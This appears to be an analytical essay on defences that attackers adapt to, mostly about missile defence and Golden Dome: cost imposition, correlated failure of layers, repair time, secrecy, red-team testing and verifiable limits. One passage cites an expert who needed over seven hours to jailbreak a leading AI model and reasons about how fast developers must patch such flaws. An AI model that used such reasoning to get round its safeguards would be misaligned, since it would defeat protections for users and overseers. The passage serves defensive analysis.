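Some strategists count an attacker's evasion as a gain if it costs the attacker more than it costs the defender, which they call cost imposition. In the best-known Cold War example, the attacker imposed the cost, as American bombers forced the Soviet Union to spend money on air defence. *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition* (Ekman, 2014) reports that McNamara used this argument in January 1966 as part of his case for buying bombers. CSBA, a Washington research institute, claims that the B-1 bomber made the Soviet Union invest in air defences "at the expense of offensive capabilities".

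It is harder to say which side paid more. Ekman, a US Air Force colonel, compares an estimate of $120 billion for Soviet surface-to-air missiles with his own estimate of $128 billion for buying American bombers and their tankers, in 1987 dollars. The estimates are close, but the Soviet one leaves out fighters, guns and radars, and the American one leaves out crews, bases and later improvements.

The CIA's *Soviet and US Defense Activities, 1970-79* (1980) allows a broader comparison because it includes running costs. The CIA estimated what Soviet forces would have cost at American prices. Over the decade, Soviet strategic forces cost about three times as much as American ones, and roughly half of the Soviet total was for strategic defence. Soviet strategic defence therefore cost about 1.5 times the entire American strategic effort. The United States spent 65% of its strategic total on intercontinental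 attack. About a third of that, or roughly 22% of the total, went on bombers. On these figures, the Soviet Union spent about seven times as much on strategic defence as the United States spent on bombers.

The true ratio was probably lower. American prices exaggerate the Soviet effort, and the comparison leaves out research. It also starts in 1970, after the United States had paid for its B-52s. The Soviet Union probably bore the greater cost in the 1970s, but the comparison doesn't show which side did over the whole Cold War.

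American bombers also did not cause all of the Soviet spending. CIA's *Comparisons of US and Soviet Expenditures for Selected Defense Programs* points out that the Soviet Union had far more territory to defend and much closer enemies. Ekman adds that the Soviet air defence command was powerful enough to have won much of the money anyway. If the ratio really was seven to one, the United States came out ahead as long as its bombers caused more than a seventh of the spending. That seems likely, but nobody has shown it, and Ekman calls the case only a qualified success. He also warns that histories of cost imposition tend to focus on successes.

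What the opponent gives up matters as well as how much it spends. Schelling cites a finding that Germany, at the height of the Second World War, devoted up to a third of its military production to air defence, leaving less for its armies. If those resources had come from German civilians, the Allies would have gained no military advantage from the diversion. Similarly, a Soviet shield might have left less money for missiles. CIA (1987) estimated that a nationwide Soviet missile defence with 3,200 interceptors would cost about 50 billion roubles, more than the Soviet Union had spent on buying strategic defences of every kind in the previous ten years.

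A country that builds a shield risks prompting the attacker to spend money on more weapons. Chevaline's decoys took up room that Britain could have used for warheads, so Moscow's defence reduced the number of British warheads even though Britain evaded it. The 200 mobile missiles in McNamara's forecast would have been expensive for the Soviet Union too, but they would have been aimed at the United States. Imposing costs on an attacker therefore works better with defences whose evasion creates no new threat. Ekman suggests strengthening American air bases in Asia enough to make some Chinese munitions obsolete. China might still respond with better missiles, but concrete aircraft shelters don't threaten China's ability to retaliate.

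Cost imposition also depends on how the opponent makes decisions. By the late 1980s American law allowed deployment of a strategic defence only if it met a version of Nitze's cost test. Yet in *Cost as a Factor in Soviet Weapons Decisionmaking*, Hull and Almquist (1989) found that American analysts seldom asked directly whether cost influenced Soviet choices of weapons. If Soviet leaders ignored cost, the United States could easily push them into bad purchases, but the expense might not make them stop buying.

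### Layers that fail together

Suppose a shield has two layers, each of which stops 80% of the warheads that reach it. If they fail independently, 20% of 20%, or 4%, get through. A trick that cuts both layers to 30% lets 70% of 70%, or 49%, through. (These figures are illustrative.)

| | Share of warheads that get through | Chance of stopping all of ten |
|---|---|---|
| No trick | 4% | 66% |
| A trick that works on one layer | 14% | 22% |
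| A trick that works on both | 49% | 0.1% |

Even a 10% chance that the attacker has a trick that works on both layers raises the average share getting through from 4% to 8.5%.

In 2020 the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency proposed backing up its Alaska and California interceptors with the ship-based SM-3 and possibly a version of THAAD. Like those interceptors, the SM-3 would hit warheads in space, so decoy balloons that worked against the first layer might well work against the SM-3 too. Balloons would be less effective against THAAD, because it would intercept warheads as they re-entered the atmosphere. But all of these systems need sensors, and according to the American Physical Society, a one-megaton explosion 400 km up would create a cloud of charged gas over 400 km wide that radar would have trouble penetrating.

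Spring wanted to add a boost-phase layer to deal with decoys. Such a layer would be more useful than another layer in space because it would fail in a different way from the others. An attacker could still combine fast-burning missiles with decoys, but would then have to make two methods work instead of one.

Connecting the layers can create a new weakness. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests checked the software and the links between sensors and weapons. These links are meant to let commanders use any sensor with the best-placed weapon. That should make each interceptor more useful, but an attacker who disrupted the network might weaken every layer at once.

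### Repairing a leaky defence

If a defence works for E days before attackers evade it, and the defender then takes R days to repair it, the defence works for a share

E / (E + R)

of the time. With 20 days to evasion and 5 to repair, it works 80% of the time. If attackers need only 2 days, it works 29% of the time. (These figures are also illustrative.) Halving the repair time raises the 29% to 44%, and so does doubling the time attackers need. The repair time starts when the evasion does, so if the defender takes four days to notice and one to fix the problem, better monitoring will help more than faster engineering.

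An expert from the UK AI Security Institute needed more than seven hours to develop a jailbreak for one leading AI model. If attackers always took seven hours, the developer would have to find and repair each weakness in under two hours for the safeguard to work 80% of the time. This estimate is rough because many people may be searching at once, and most are less skilled than the institute's experts.

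These percentages are misleading if attackers can tell when a defence is down. Suppose they make 10 attempts a day while it works and 100 a day while it is down. If it works 80% of the time, 71% of the attempts will come while it is down. An attacker who needs only one success can wait for a gap, so fast repair is much better protection against a steady stream of spam than against a single planned attack.

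Missile defences are also slow to fix. The American Physical Society counts seven major attempts in about 15 years to fix the kill vehicle on the interceptors in Alaska and California. The Pentagon cancelled the last attempt in 2019, after it had run into serious technical problems and its cost had tripled. Software changes can be much faster, but a defence that needs new hardware to fix its flaws has to work well when it is deployed.

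### What to keep secret

The details of Golden Dome are still largely secret more than a year after its announcement, according to War on the Rocks. When El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reported on the first stage, a spokesperson declined to say more, citing operational security. Secrecy makes sense because an attacker who doesn't know how a defence works will take longer to find a way past it.

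But a secret defence can't discourage an attack. Schelling argues that in a purely hostile contest each side always prefers its opponent not to adapt, while in other contests it may want the opponent to do so. A defender who expects an attack whatever happens should therefore hide as much of the defence as possible. If the attacker might give up, as a spammer might, the defender should want the attacker to know that the defence is strong.

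Secrecy can also make a rival's response larger. If Chinese planners don't know how many interceptors the United States intends to build, they are likely to assume a high number. A sensible compromise is to publish the size and purpose of a defence but keep its methods secret. Rivals can often count interceptor silos from satellites, while the software that picks out warheads is much harder to observe. An email provider can say that it varies its thresholds at random without revealing today's threshold. The drawback for missile defence is that an attacker can use the published number to work out how many warheads would exhaust the shield.

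Outside experts need to see the methods too, or they can't look for weaknesses. The defender can give a few of them access without publishing anything, but then the public has to trust the defender's account of what the experts found.

### Testing before deployment

In a good test, skilled people with full knowledge of the defence try to beat it. This group, often called a red team, should be free to change its methods after each failure. The defender then learns roughly how much time and other resources evasion takes, which can't be learned from a test against past attacks.

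The American Physical Society describes how reviewers have repeatedly found problems in American missile defence. In 1998 a panel led by General Larry Welch called the programme a "rush to failure" and recommended restructuring it. Four years later President Bush ordered a faster deployment, and the Pentagon exempted the system from its normal rule of testing weapons before buying them. The Pentagon installed most of the interceptors before their design had passed an intercept test.

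In 2010 Congress asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, for a study. JASON recommended giving outside laboratories full inside knowledge of the programme so they could challenge it as red teams. The Missile Defense Agency released an unclassified summary seven years later. In 2011 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, stressed the importance of telling warheads from other objects. The National Academies concluded in 2012 that the system lacked basic features it needed even against limited threats. According to the American Physical Society, the Pentagon has since worked on some of these problems but hasn't solved them.

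The reviewers found the weaknesses early enough, but they had no power to delay the system. Some officials would say that waiting was too dangerous, and the National Academies acknowledged that the government had put a high value on deploying something quickly, even with limited capability. North Korea did not test an ICBM until 2017, 13 years after the first interceptors went into their silos. The government could not have known that in 2002, but deploying early added very little protection in those years and left the United States with interceptors that were difficult to fix.

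A red team's failure to beat a defence is also weaker evidence than its success. If each attempt had a 14% chance of working, independently of the others, the team would still have about a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row. A foreign weapons laboratory may also think of something the team didn't.

### Limits that both sides can check

If a defence and the response to it would leave both sides worse off, they may do better to limit both. Each side then has to be able to detect cheating in time to respond. Suppose a country would need six years to build a forbidden shield. If its rival would notice after two years and need three more to restore its deterrent, the rival can safely accept the limit. If it would notice only after four years, it would be a year too late and has reason to start building now. (The numbers of years are invented.)

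Large radars and interceptor silos are fairly easy to count, but their purpose can be much harder to verify. The American dispute over the purpose of the Tallinn system, for example, lasted years. Satellites also can't detect a software change that makes an interceptor better at finding warheads. Limits therefore work best on things that are large, slow to build and difficult to use for another purpose.

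Spring objects that limits on defences can encourage more offensive weapons, citing the growth in Soviet warheads after the ABM Treaty. The treaty may not have caused that growth, but verification wasn't enough to end the competition while both sides could still add warheads. A better agreement would limit the likely responses as well as the defence.

Congress could also limit Golden Dome without a treaty. A November 2026 Congressional Research Service report, cited by El Cronista, says lawmakers could use defence legislation to decide how far the project goes. Russia and China could easily read such a law, but the deletion of "limited" in 2016 would give them reason to doubt it would last. Agreements are no use against spammers, because nobody can sign for all of them.

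### Questions to answer before deploying

Whether to deploy a defence that will be evaded depends first on how bad a single failure would be. The American Physical Society estimates that one nuclear warhead could kill a million people in a large American city. If ten warheads were heading for ten such cities, a shield that gave each warhead a 4% chance of getting through would reduce the expected deaths from 10 million to 400,000, but there would still be about a one-in-three chance that at least one city would be hit. The shield would be extremely valuable if the attack would have come with or without it, but a president who took more risks because of it could easily make the country less safe.

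The other questions are about how the attacker will respond and whether the defender can cope:

- If the defence works, will the attacker quit, choose another target or pay whatever evasion costs?
- Which trick would weaken every layer, and has anyone with full knowledge of the defence tried to find it?
- How soon will the defender notice an evasion, and can it repair the defence before too much harm is done?
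- Would the defender still be better off after the largest response the attacker could afford?
- What result would make the defender stop?

It is best to settle the last question before spending most of the money. According to The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*, the Pentagon has set aside $3.2 billion for prototypes of Golden Dome's orbital interceptors, and the production contracts could be worth tens of billions. General Guetlein has promised to drop the interceptors if they cost too much. His promise would mean more if he named a price, and the countermeasures the prototypes have to beat, before the companies start building satellites in quantity.
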